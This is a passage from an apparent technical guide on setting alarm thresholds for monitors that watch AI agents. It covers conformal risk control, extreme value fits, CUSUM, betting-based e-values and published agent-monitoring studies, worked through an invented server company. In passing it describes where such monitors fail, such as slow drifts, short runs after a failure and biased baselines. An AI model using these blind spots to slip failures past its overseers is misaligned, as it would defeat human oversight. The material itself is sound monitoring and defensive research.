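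The table compares the three rules on the servers. The last two columns show each rule's typical threshold and how many failures that threshold would catch.

| Rule | Calibration alarms allowed | Average false alarm rate | Chance of exceeding the 2% budget | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 20 | 2.10% | 56% | 3.07 points | 82% |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 2.00% | 47% | 3.09 points | 82% |
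| 95% bound | 12 | 1.30% | 3.8% | 3.21 points | 78% |

With the extra protection, the company misses about one more failure a week. More data reduces the number of extra misses. With 10,000 calibration tasks, the 95% bound allows about 176 alarms, and the average false alarm rate rises to 1.8%, close to the full budget.

Conformal risk control suits a company that recalibrates often, because high and low false alarm rates even out over many calibration sets. The 95% bound is better for a company that will keep the same threshold for months. Schirmer and colleagues tried both kinds of guarantee on language-model outputs and found, as expected, that the threshold from conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions than the more cautious threshold from their high-probability rule. That rule uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also covers losses between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no alarm,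 this bound is stricter than necessary and would allow the server company 10 calibration alarms instead of 12.

The guarantee from conformal risk control requires exchangeable tasks, whereas the high-probability bound requires independent ones, as Gao stresses. Neither guarantee holds if the tasks change, for example to include a kind of request that the calibration set doesn't contain.

Tied scores need care, especially when a language model gives whole numbers from 1 to 10. Suppose 8 of 1,000 healthy tasks have a highest score of 9 or 10, and another 37 have a highest score of 8. Conformal risk control allows 19 alarms, so the threshold has to be 8, with an alarm only for scores strictly above it. This produces 8 calibration alarms, fewer than half the number allowed. If the code mistakenly used "at least 8", there would be 45. Gao found and corrected a mistake of this kind in his own code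 during a late check. No decision changed, because no test score equaled a threshold.

### The smallest usable calibration set

Both guarantees require a minimum number of tasks. Even with no calibration alarms at all, conformal risk control needs 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, which means

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For the high-probability bound, the sum with no alarms is (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be at most δ. This gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

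| False-alarm budget | Conformal risk control | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 tasks | 59 tasks |
| 2% | 49 tasks | 149 tasks |
| 1% | 99 tasks | 299 tasks |
| 0.1% | 999 tasks | 2,995 tasks |

Tong and colleagues also give 59 tasks for a 5% budget at 95% confidence. They list 45 tasks for a 10% budget at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% budget at 90%, but their formula gives 29 for the first and 45 for the second.

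These are the minimum sizes for setting a threshold, and the resulting threshold may be a poor one. With 49 healthy tasks and a 2% budget, the company would use the highest score on record as its threshold. The false alarm rate would average 2%, but one calibration set in 20 would give a rate of at least 5.9%, which is about 118 false alarms a day.

The plain quantile is risky below the minimum number of tasks because it still produces a threshold. With 20 tasks and a 2% budget, it too would use the highest score, but the false alarm rate would average 4.8%. The other two rules give no finite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm, which meets any false-alarm budget but catches nothing. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent that used business software, the calibration set contained only 23 independent healthy cases, while a 10% budget at 95% confidence needs 29. He reported that no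 threshold could be justified and did not count the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success.

On the servers, the minimum matters mainly for small groups of tasks. Suppose the company gives database moves their own budget of 0.1% because interrupting a healthy move is expensive. The agent makes 100 moves a day, so conformal risk control would need about ten days of records, and the 95% bound would need about thirty.

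### Extrapolating beyond the recorded scores

Extreme value theory makes it possible to set a threshold with fewer records by using the moderately high scores to estimate how often much higher ones will occur. Siffer and colleagues trace its origin to the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Scientists then had to work out how high to build dikes so that waves would have an extremely low chance of topping them.

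The method starts with a cut-off u that is high but still has a fair number of scores above it. For many distributions, the amount by which scores exceed a high enough cut-off approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

Pr(s − u > x | s > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how far scores typically extend above the cut-off, and the shape ξ describes the tail. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very high scores remain fairly common. With a ξ of zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and with a negative ξ there is a highest possible score. If N of the n recorded scores are above the cut-off, the threshold for a budget of α is

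t = u + (σ/ξ) × [(N / (nα))^ξ − 1],

or u + σ × ln(N / (nα)) when ξ is zero.

Suppose the company has 200 healthy database moves. In 20 of them, the highest score is above the cut-off of 2.56 points, by an average of 0.33 points. With a budget of 0.1%, N / (nα) is 100, so the formula has to give a threshold that the highest score exceeds 100 times less often than it exceeds the cut-off. The table shows this threshold for three shapes, each with an average excess of 0.33 points.

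| Shape ξ | Threshold | Actual false alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.75 points | 0.18% | 60% |
| 0 | 4.08 points | 0.045% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 4.56 points | 0.005% | 29% |
| Correct threshold | 3.89 points | 0.1% | 54% |

With only 20 scores above the cut-off, an error of 0.2 in the estimated shape is quite common, so the company could get any of these thresholds. Theory gives a shape of zero for a normal distribution at very high cut-offs, but the threshold it produces here is still too high because the approximation is not exact at a cut-off of 2.56 points. A higher cut-off would improve the approximation but leave fewer scores for estimating the shape.

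The method of Siffer and colleagues assumes that scores are independent and come from an unchanging distribution whose tail approaches the Pareto form. They describe it as making no assumption about the distribution, but these are still assumptions, though weaker ones. They also offer a version for drifting data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that a large majority of well-known distributions satisfy the tail condition. They also explain that some assumption is unavoidable because regions without data contain no information.

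The assumption is hard to defend when the highest healthy scores have a different cause from the rest. Suppose one database move in 500 coincides with a backup and scores around 10 points. These moves alone would cause false alarms at twice the 0.1% budget, but a sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The company would then fit the tail to ordinary noise, and the fit would not reveal the problem. The method also makes little sense for whole-number scores from a language model, which have no smooth tail to fit.

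Fitting can also fail outright. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, a 2024 comparison of detectors, reports that the required Pareto parameters could not be calculated for some methods.

Pasche and colleagues warn that the fitted threshold can be too low in a finite sample, and suggest a more cautious version. For a budget of 0.1%, the company would estimate the level that 0.05% of scores exceed, calculate a 99.95% confidence interval for it, and set the threshold at the upper end. The false alarm rate then stays within the budget on average, provided that intervals calculated this way contain the true level 99.95% of the time. This condition again depends on the Pareto approximation, and with 20 scores above the cut-off the interval would be so wide that the monitor would miss most failures.

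Some uses of the theory barely extrapolate. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the tail to the highest 2% of scores, requires at least 30 scores above the cut-off, and aims for a threshold that 1% of scores exceed. It therefore needs at least 1,500 scores, about 15 of which would lie above the threshold. The fit smooths an estimate that the company could get by counting, which is much safer than extrapolating 100 times beyond the cut-off.

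Gao avoids extrapolation and leaves the monitor without a threshold when there are too few records. For the database moves, the company could follow him and wait ten days, and have people check the moves in the meantime. If it needs a threshold sooner, it can use the fitted one until it has enough records to replace it.

### Calibrating for misses

The company can use the same counting method to limit misses instead of false alarms. It takes the highest score of each recorded failure. With m recorded failures, M(t) misses at threshold t and a miss budget of β, conformal risk control takes the highest threshold for which

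(M(t) + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ β.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used their method in this way on medical images, where a model marks the pixels that belong to a polyp in the gut. They set a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels that the model missed and calibrated on 1,000 labelled images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The method therefore met the limit on average, but the share exceeded 10% in many individual splits.

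Healthy tasks cannot replace labelled failures here, because they don't show how high failures score. Suppose the company has 60 recorded failures, about 15 days' worth if it finds them all, and wants to miss at most 20%. Conformal risk control allows 11 misses among the 60, which typically gives a threshold of 3.16 points and about 32 false alarms a day. The 95% bound allows only 6 misses, which lowers the threshold to about 2.82 points and raises false alarms to over 90 a day.

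This also shows whether the company can meet both budgets at once. The false-alarm budget sets the lowest acceptable threshold, and the miss budget sets the highest. With conformal risk control for both, any threshold from 3.09 to 3.16 points is acceptable. But if the company wants 95% confidence that it will stay within the miss budget, the threshold can be no higher than 2.82 points, which is too low for the false-alarm budget. To meet both budgets, the company would then need more recorded failures or a better score.

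Tong and colleagues faced a similar shortage in data on the onset of state-led mass killings. Only 60 of 6,365 observations were positive, and missing an onset is much worse than raising a false alarm. They concluded that analysts who could accept a false alarm rate of up to 40% might keep the miss rate to about 20%, with 90% confidence.

If a company learns of failures only through the monitor's alarms, every recorded failure scores above the current threshold, and the measured miss rate is zero however many failures the monitor misses. The company needs failures from other sources, such as customer complaints, random checks of tasks that raised no alarm, or faults it introduces on purpose. Deliberate faults are easy to collect, but a threshold that catches them may miss real failures if those score lower.

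### When an alarm changes later scores

In some monitors, an alarm affects the scores that follow. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that schedules maintenance on machines such as aircraft engines. A learned model uses the latest 30 cycles of sensor data to predict how many cycles an engine has left. The monitor compares each prediction with the last few it accepted for the same engine. If an earlier prediction was 80 cycles, for example, the engine should have about 70 left ten cycles later. The score mainly measures how far the new prediction is from this expected value.

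When the score is above the threshold, the monitor passes the decision to a person and leaves the prediction out of its history so that a bad reading doesn't distort later comparisons. But if the prediction has shifted for a harmless reason and doesn't shift back, the monitor keeps comparing new predictions with an outdated history, so one false alarm can lead to a run of them.

Calibrating such a monitor in the obvious way, by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from healthy readings, can produce more false alarms than the intended 5%. The calculation assumes that the monitor accepts every reading, so it leaves out the runs of alarms that occur in use. It also treats readings as interchangeable, although consecutive ones share 29 of their 30 cycles. On a standard set of simulated engine data, a monitor that compared each prediction with the last five raised alarms on 14.0%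 of healthy readings, nearly three times the target. One engine in ten had false alarms on about a third or more of its readings.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole trajectories, each of which is the full series of readings from one engine. They try multiplying the per-reading threshold by factors of 1 or more. For each factor, they replay every calibration trajectory through the monitor, which accepts and rejects readings as it would in use, and record the share of readings that set off an alarm. They then choose the smallest factor that satisfies conformal risk control, with this share as the loss.

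A higher threshold can cause more alarms. Suppose an engine's last accepted predictions were steady, and then a single odd one arrives. A low threshold would reject it and cause one alarm. A slightly higher threshold would accept it, and the normal predictions that follow might then look suspicious by comparison and cause several alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control offers no protection when a loss can rise in this way, and that the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that when the loss never rises as the threshold increases, the chosen threshold stays stable when one more data point arrives, and this stability produces the guarantee.

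ConfGuard adopts a remedy from Angelopoulos and colleagues, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one. The new loss never increases with the threshold and is never smaller than the real loss, so a limit on it also limits the real loss. The resulting threshold may be higher than the real loss requires. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting the average loss curve instead of each individual curve. Correcting the average gives a lower curve, but the method then applies the budget directly, without the correction for a finite sample.

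To test the method, Arunkumar and colleagues split the test engines in half and used each half to choose the factor for the other. The target was 5% throughout.

| Engines | Accepted predictions in the comparison | False alarms, calibrated per reading | False alarms, calibrated per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, one operating condition | 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 100, one operating condition | 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
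| 100, one operating condition | 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 248, six operating conditions | 10 | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| 248, six operating conditions | 30 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

With a history of 30 predictions, the per-reading threshold was already high enough, so the method left it unchanged. The method raised the threshold by 40% in one half of the engines and 44% in the other when the history was only five predictions. Its benefit therefore depends on how strongly one alarm affects the next scores, and a longer history can reduce the need to raise the threshold.

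They also simulated fleets whose predictions had different kinds of error. Each of ten repetitions used 50 calibration trajectories and 400 new ones. When the monitor followed engines to failure, the per-reading method caused false alarms on 9.8% of healthy readings on average, compared with 3.3% for the trajectory method. Even when calibration and test engines came from the same simulated fleet, one repetition reached 5.5%, which is consistent with a guarantee about the average.

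Each trajectory counts only once, however many readings it contains, so the method needs at least 19 trajectories for a 5% budget and 99 for a 1% budget. With a 1% budget and 50 calibration engines in each half, it produced a monitor that never raised an alarm. The guarantee also holds only on average across engines. With a history of five predictions, the calibrated monitor still raised alarms on at least 8.4% of healthy readings for one engine in ten.

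The server company needs to replay whole tasks only for some budgets. Whatever the threshold, the monitor accepts every reading in a task until the first alarm. If each task starts with an empty history, the company can therefore calculate scores as if the monitor accepted everything, and a task will contain an alarm exactly when the highest of these scores is above the threshold. So the simple method still works for a budget that allows alarms in 2% of tasks. If the budget instead limits the total number of alarms, the company has to replay each task with the real monitor. If a rejected reading on server 12 also affects the next task there, the company has to replay longer periods, such as a server's whole day, and count each one as a single calibration record.

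## Raising alarms over long tasks

Every threshold so far applies to the score of a single action, which suits failures that move one deviation a long way. Other failures move every later deviation a little. Suppose that once a week the server company's agent moves all of a customer's services to new machines, which takes 200 actions. Partway through, it installs a faulty logging program that adds 1 point of load to every later reading. (The company's figures are again invented, and from here on the monitor counts only upward deviations.)

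To limit false alarms to 2% of these tasks, the threshold for a single action must be 3.72 points. Each action after the fault then has a 0.33% chance of setting off an alarm, which adds up to a 15% chance within 50 actions. The average of 50 healthy deviations has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, so an average of 1 point is seven standard deviations above normal and strong evidence of a fault. A monitor that checks each action separately can't use that evidence.

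The fault can do damage while evidence is being gathered. Averaging over w actions divides the standard deviation by √w, so a shift of δ points is three standard deviations above zero after about 9/δ² actions. That is 9 actions for a shift of 1 point, 36 for half a point and 144 for a quarter of a point.

### Several high scores in a row

The simplest way to base an alarm on more than one action is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after several consecutive high scores. If the company requires three in a row, it can lower the threshold to 1.67 points. A healthy action exceeds that about 4.8% of the time, but the chance that three given healthy actions in a row all exceed it is only about 1 in 9,300.

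The rule detects the logging fault within 50 actions 45% of the time, three times as often as the single-action threshold. It is still slow because only a quarter of the faulty actions exceed 1.67 points, and one lower reading resets the count. It also treats a deviation of 1.7 points the same as one of 10. It can't react before the third action and will nearly always miss a fault that affects only one, so it suits lasting overloads but not the deletion of a backup.

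The calculation assumes that deviations during healthy operation are independent. If half of all high readings were followed by another high one, three in a row would be about 110 times as common as under independence.

### Adding up the excess

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for continuous inspection, keeps the size of each deviation. Let z_t be the deviation of action t, divided by its healthy standard deviation. Starting from S_0 = 0, the monitor calculates

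S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k pulls the sum down on healthy actions, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero. By default, the statistics program JMP sets k to half the shift that the user wants to detect. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same advice and adds a second sum for downward shifts.

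The CUSUM uses half the shift because of the form of the likelihood ratio. For a normal deviation z with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood ratio of "shifted by δ" to "healthy" is δ × (z − δ/2). With k = δ/2, the CUSUM therefore adds up this ratio, apart from the constant factor δ, and restarts from zero whenever the total falls below zero, which means "healthy" fits the data since the last restart better.

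Here is a run with k = 0.5 and h = 5, in which the fault begins at action 3:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation z | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| CUSUM S | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The alarm comes at action 10, although no deviation was above 2.2 and no two neighbouring ones were above 1.67. The sum was last at zero after action 2, which suggests that the fault began at action 3, so reviewers can start looking there.

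Engineers compare such rules by their average run length, which SAS, another maker of statistics software, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift. JMP gives these values for a three-sigma rule, which raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean, and for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

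| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast and also raises fewer false alarms. SigmaXL, a spreadsheet add-in, calculates the same two CUSUM values for no shift and a shift of one standard deviation. It also calculates the values when the sum starts at h/2 instead of zero. When a shift is present from the start, this head start reduces the average delay from 10.4 samples to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. This could suit an agent that may misread its instructions and go wrong from the first action.

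SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* notes that these standard values apply to charts that detect shifts in both directions, and that they assume the shift occurs at the start and the healthy mean and standard deviation are known.

An average of 465 actions between false alarms is also too short for long tasks, since about a third of healthy 200-action tasks would set off an alarm. For the 2% budget, the company has to raise h to about 7.3. The table compares the three rules at this budget:

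| Alarm rule | 1-point fault detected within 50 actions | Average delay, lasting 1-point fault | Average delay, lasting 4-point fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deviation above 3.72 | 15% | 303 actions | 1.6 actions |
| Three in a row above 1.67 | 45% | 83 actions | 3.1 actions |
| CUSUM above 7.3 | Over 99% | 15 actions | 2.6 actions |

The single-action threshold remains the fastest for large faults. It also catches 61% of faults that shift only one deviation by 4 points. The CUSUM usually misses these because each adds only about 3.5 to the sum. The company can cover both kinds of failure, with a small loss in performance, by running both rules and giving each half the budget. Detection of the one-action fault then falls from 61% to 54%, and the CUSUM's average delay for the 1-point fault rises from 15 actions to 16.

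### Betting against a healthy task

The right value of h depends on the length of the task, which the company may not know in advance. Betting methods use a threshold that works for any length. The monitor starts with evidence E_0 = 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each action, like a gambler who stakes all their money on every round. The only condition is that on a healthy task the factor's expected value, given everything seen so far, is at most 1. The game is then fair or unfavourable, so the evidence should not grow on average unless something is wrong.

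*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested. An e-process is a sequence whose value when testing stops is an e-value, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

This property limits false alarms. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α and freezes it at that moment. Freezing amounts to multiplying by 1 from then on, so the expected value of the evidence on a healthy task is still at most 1. Let p_n be the probability that a healthy task has set off an alarm by action n. The frozen evidence is at least 1/α in those tasks and never negative in the others, which gives

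1 ≥ expected frozen evidence ≥ p_n × (1/α),

and therefore p_n ≤ α. Because this holds for every n, the probability that a healthy task ever sets off an alarm is at most α. The result is known as Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who published it in 1939.

For the servers, a suitable factor is the likelihood ratio for a 1-point shift, e^(z − 0.5), whose expected value on a healthy action is exactly 1. With a budget of 2%, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 50. The ten deviations from the CUSUM example give:

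| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 4.06 | 0.74 | 2.72 | 5.47 | 1.22 | 2.46 |
| Evidence | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 30 | 37 | 90 |

The alarm again comes at action 10. But the simple version has a serious weakness in long tasks, because the evidence keeps shrinking while the task is healthy. After 100 healthy actions, the logarithm of the evidence averages −50, and a 1-point fault adds only about 0.5 per action. It would take about 100 faulty actions to bring the evidence back to its starting value.

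The company can avoid this by dividing the initial evidence into 200 equal parts and starting to bet with one part at each action. The total still has an expected value of at most 1 on a healthy task, so the guarantee holds. To raise the alarm on its own, the part that starts when the fault does has to grow by a factor of 200 × 50 = 10,000, which takes about 18 actions. This is slightly slower than the CUSUM's 15, but the company doesn't have to work out a value of h.

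This method requires knowing the distribution of healthy deviations. If their standard deviation were 1.2 points instead of 1, the factor's expected value would be 1.25 and the bound would no longer hold.

### Learned evidence against a plain threshold

When the score comes from a language model, nobody knows its distribution, so the likelihood ratio has to be estimated. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this for agents whose steps a separate model scores. At each step t, they train a classifier to predict from all the scores so far whether the run will fail. By Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratio is

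M_t = [Pr(failure | scores) / Pr(success | scores)] × [Pr(success) / Pr(failure)].

An estimated ratio may not satisfy the condition for Ville's inequality. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set aside some of their recorded runs, find the highest M_t in each successful run, and use a high-probability bound to choose the threshold from these maxima.

They compared this with other rules on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. The results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, show the differences at a false-alarm budget of 40%:

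| Score and threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from successful runs (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, threshold from successful runs | 12% | 36% |

The e-valuator had the highest detection rate of the rules that stayed within the false alarm budget. But the calibrated raw score used less than a third of that budget, possibly because many scores were tied and no threshold could get closer to the limit. The last two rows therefore have different false alarm rates, so they don't establish which score ranks runs better.

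The e-valuator was also faster. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it took 5.5 steps on average to stop a failing run at a budget of 30%, while the other rules took at least 6.8. Stopping runs early cut the tokens (the units of text a model processes) to 84% of the original number, but also reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. That is little better than skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would have saved about as many tokens and left accuracy at about 48%. The method did clearly better than random skipping on its best dataset, where it kept up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

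Schirmer and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They compared two versions of the e-valuator with two single thresholds on the raw score, one set by conformal risk control and the other by their stricter high-probability rule. All four monitors received the same scores and calibration data. On MATH, they tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a small Mistral model, which solved 26%.

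False alarms stayed within the budget, except that the "anytime" e-valuator exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model. But it had the highest detection rate at small budgets. The e-valuator with a calibrated threshold detected about as many wrong solutions as the high-probability threshold. Alarms from the single thresholds came about halfway through a solution, and those from both e-valuators came much later.

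Schirmer and colleagues also tested the monitors on two datasets for detecting harmful text. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and a model trained on that dataset scored them for harm word by word. The single thresholds had the highest detection rates on FineHarm, close to 100%. The other dataset, from Anthropic, contains longer conversations in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored these conversations, and the calibrated e-valuator detected the most, though no monitor reached 80%. All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm budgets on both datasets, and the single thresholds were again faster.

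The measure of delay somewhat favours monitors that catch only easy cases. It is the average share of steps completed before a correct alarm, so missed failures don't count. A monitor that also catches some difficult failures late will have a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. The measure also counts from the start of the output, not from the first error.

The two papers may disagree partly because their scores differ. On mathematics, they used different models to judge the steps. These judges read the whole solution so far, so each score already reflects earlier steps, and combining the scores may add little if the judge is good. A load deviation concerns only one action, so adding up deviations can reveal much more. For a judge that reads the whole task, the company should try a single calibrated threshold first and keep the e-valuator only if it detects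 more failures at the same measured false alarm rate.

### Learning rules for the bet

The e-valuator takes the judge's scores as given. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, instead learn a signal designed for betting. They start with simple conditions on the run so far, such as "the tool call failed" and "the agent repeated an earlier action", and search for combinations that hold on most steps of failing runs but fewer steps of successful ones. The result is a set of rules that people can read. At each step the signal X is 1 if any rule applies and 0 otherwise, and the monitor multiplies its evidence by

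e^(λX) / (1 − p + p × e^λ).

Here p is a reference level between the share of steps where the rules apply in successful runs and the share in failing runs, and λ is the size of the bet.

The test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues, and a coding agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B. The search produced seven rules from 5,356 candidate conditions and 180 runs. With p = 0.78 and λ of about 0.33, a step where a rule applies multiplies the evidence by 1.07, and any other step multiplies it by 0.77. One step where no rule applies therefore cancels about four where one does. The alarm requires evidence of 100, so it can't come before step 73 even if a rule applies at every step. The monitor is useful for cutting short hopeless runs but far too slow to prevent damage.

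On the other 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failures and 3 of 22 successes, and saved 34% of the tokens. The share of finished runs that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved issues fell from 22 to 19. The false alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 35%.

That rate is consistent with the threshold of 100, which would limit false alarms to 1% if the reference level were exactly right. The guarantee also allows for a share of successful runs, set at 10% here, on which the rules apply unusually often. It includes further terms for how much the learned rules depend on individual training runs. In return, Chen and colleagues can use the same runs for learning and calibration, which helps when records are scarce. The guarantee requires that future runs of each kind resemble the recorded ones and that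 changing a few training runs has little effect on the monitor.

### The number of actions left

Gathering evidence helps only if the task continues long enough after the failure begins. Dubey measured this with a monitor that applies CUSUM to prediction errors. The monitor tracks three channels at each step of an agent's run: the content of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action, such as the tool, the response time and any error. A small recurrent network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step in each channel.

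The monitor divides each error by its usual size on healthy runs and takes the largest squared value in each channel. It standardises this value, subtracts an allowance and adds the result to that channel's CUSUM. The score for the step is the highest of the three sums. Separate sums matter because the uncertainty channel has only 4 of the 43 measurements, so averaging over all 43 would dilute a shift that affects only those 4. In Dubey's tests, using separate sums contributed more than the choice of network, and a different network did better than the original once it used them too.

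Dubey sets the threshold by applying the plain quantile rule to the highest score from each run in a separate set of healthy runs, so no formula for run lengths is needed.

The comparison was with a Mahalanobis distance that looks at each step without memory. Across 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, the CUSUM monitor's advantage in detection rate depended on how many steps remained after the failure began:

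| Steps after the failure began | Advantage in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

The same effect explains a difference between two models. The monitor detected 57% of failures in long research tasks by a Qwen model and 38% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's runs had a median of 4 steps left after the failure, compared with 8 for Qwen. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, the detection rates were 56% and 53%.

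It also helps explain why the CUSUM monitor detected only 4.8% of failures in the 1,882 runs recorded by another research group. Of the failing runs, 61% ended within three steps of the failure, and neither monitor detected any of these. Only 53 of the 771 failures left nine or more steps before the run ended. The CUSUM monitor detected 51% of those, and the Mahalanobis distance detected 17%. Those 53 runs account for about 27 of the CUSUM monitor's 37 correct alarms.

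The company's ordinary tasks have only ten actions, so a failure halfway through leaves too few for a CUSUM that needs 15 to raise an alarm. But some faults outlast the task. If the logging program stays on a server between tasks, the company can keep one running sum per server across tasks. It would then have to set h from the server's whole history and reset the sum after each repair.

More time doesn't help when a failure produces no excess error. Dubey found that the monitors caught between 66% and 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of five collections, but that every monitor based on the surprise at each step missed slow changes. If each step follows naturally from the last, a model that predicts the next step will register little surprise. A shift smaller than a sum's allowance also adds nothing to the sum on average, so a 0.3-point fault on the servers could go unnoticed for a long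 time.

### Warnings before the failure

The methods above rely on evidence that something has gone wrong. A monitor can also estimate how likely the current situation is to lead to a failure. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen. Neither action breaks a rule against leaving the stove unattended for more than ten minutes, but the risk grows with every minute.

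ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination to another and uses the frequencies as transition probabilities. From these, it calculates the chance that the current situation will eventually lead to a violation, and raises an alarm when that chance is too high. (Wang and Wei put the threshold on the probability of remaining safe, which is one minus this chance.)

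They tested it in a driving simulator on seven scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision, and measured false alarms on safe drives:

| Alarm when the predicted chance of a violation exceeds | False alarms in safe scenarios | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0.01 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| 50% | 75% | 0.01 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 23.0 seconds |
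| 30% | 100% | 0.77 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 38.7 seconds |

The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a threshold that also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the alarm didn't distinguish danger from normal driving. The average warning time is therefore meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate. At the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. A count of detected violations would treat even a warning of 0.01 seconds as a success.

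In a second test, a language model controlled a simulated household robot, and any alarm stopped the task. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed their task. When the alarm was raised above a 10% predicted chance of a violation, 2.6% of runs were unsafe, but only 10.4% completed their task. With a 70% threshold, 29.2% were unsafe and 49.0% completed their task.

The predictions rely on the assumption that the future depends only on the current combination of facts, not on how the agent got there. If the facts left out how long the stove had been on, the calculated risk would be the same after one minute as after nine. Wang and Wei also used only 30 recorded runs per scenario or task, although by their own analysis they needed at least 185 for driving and 530 for the household robot to guarantee accurate probabilities. The server company could use the method for risks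 that build up through recognisable stages, such as a disk that fills while a backup is running. It would be of little use for the logging program, because the list of facts would probably not include that program.

### When healthy deviations drift

A CUSUM relies on healthy deviations varying around a fixed mean. If the mean rises by 1 point for a harmless reason, such as a busy afternoon, the sum grows as it would after a 1-point fault and sets off an alarm after about 15 actions. In Hong's robot simulations, the error wandered even without a fault, so CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of normal runs.

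Even a small error in the estimated mean matters, because it enters the sum at every action. If the company sets the healthy mean 0.2 points too low, the share of healthy 200-action tasks with a false alarm rises from 2% to about 20%. The same error raises the single-action threshold's rate only to about 4%. Averaging 25 healthy actions typically leaves an error of 0.2 points, and averaging 100 still leaves about 0.1, so a CUSUM needs more baseline data than a single-action threshold.

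Correlation between deviations has a similar effect, even if the mean stays the same. Suppose neighbouring deviations have a correlation of 0.5, which fades as they get further apart. Each deviation still has a standard deviation of 1 point, but the variance of a long sum is three times as large as it is for independent deviations. The average time between false alarms falls from about 10,000 actions to roughly 200, and more than half of healthy 200-action tasks set off an alarm. Correlation hardly affects the single-action threshold. Betting has the same problem as CUSUM, because after a high deviation the expected value of the next factor is above 1.

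Dubey sets the threshold h from the maxima of healthy tasks, which accounts for drift and correlation present in the calibration tasks. This slows detection, because h has to be high enough to allow for the most extreme healthy tasks. The method doesn't help if the recorded tasks are too few or vary too little. In a test of 30 runs with more random sampling of the agent's words, Dubey's monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, even with a baseline from runs at the same setting.

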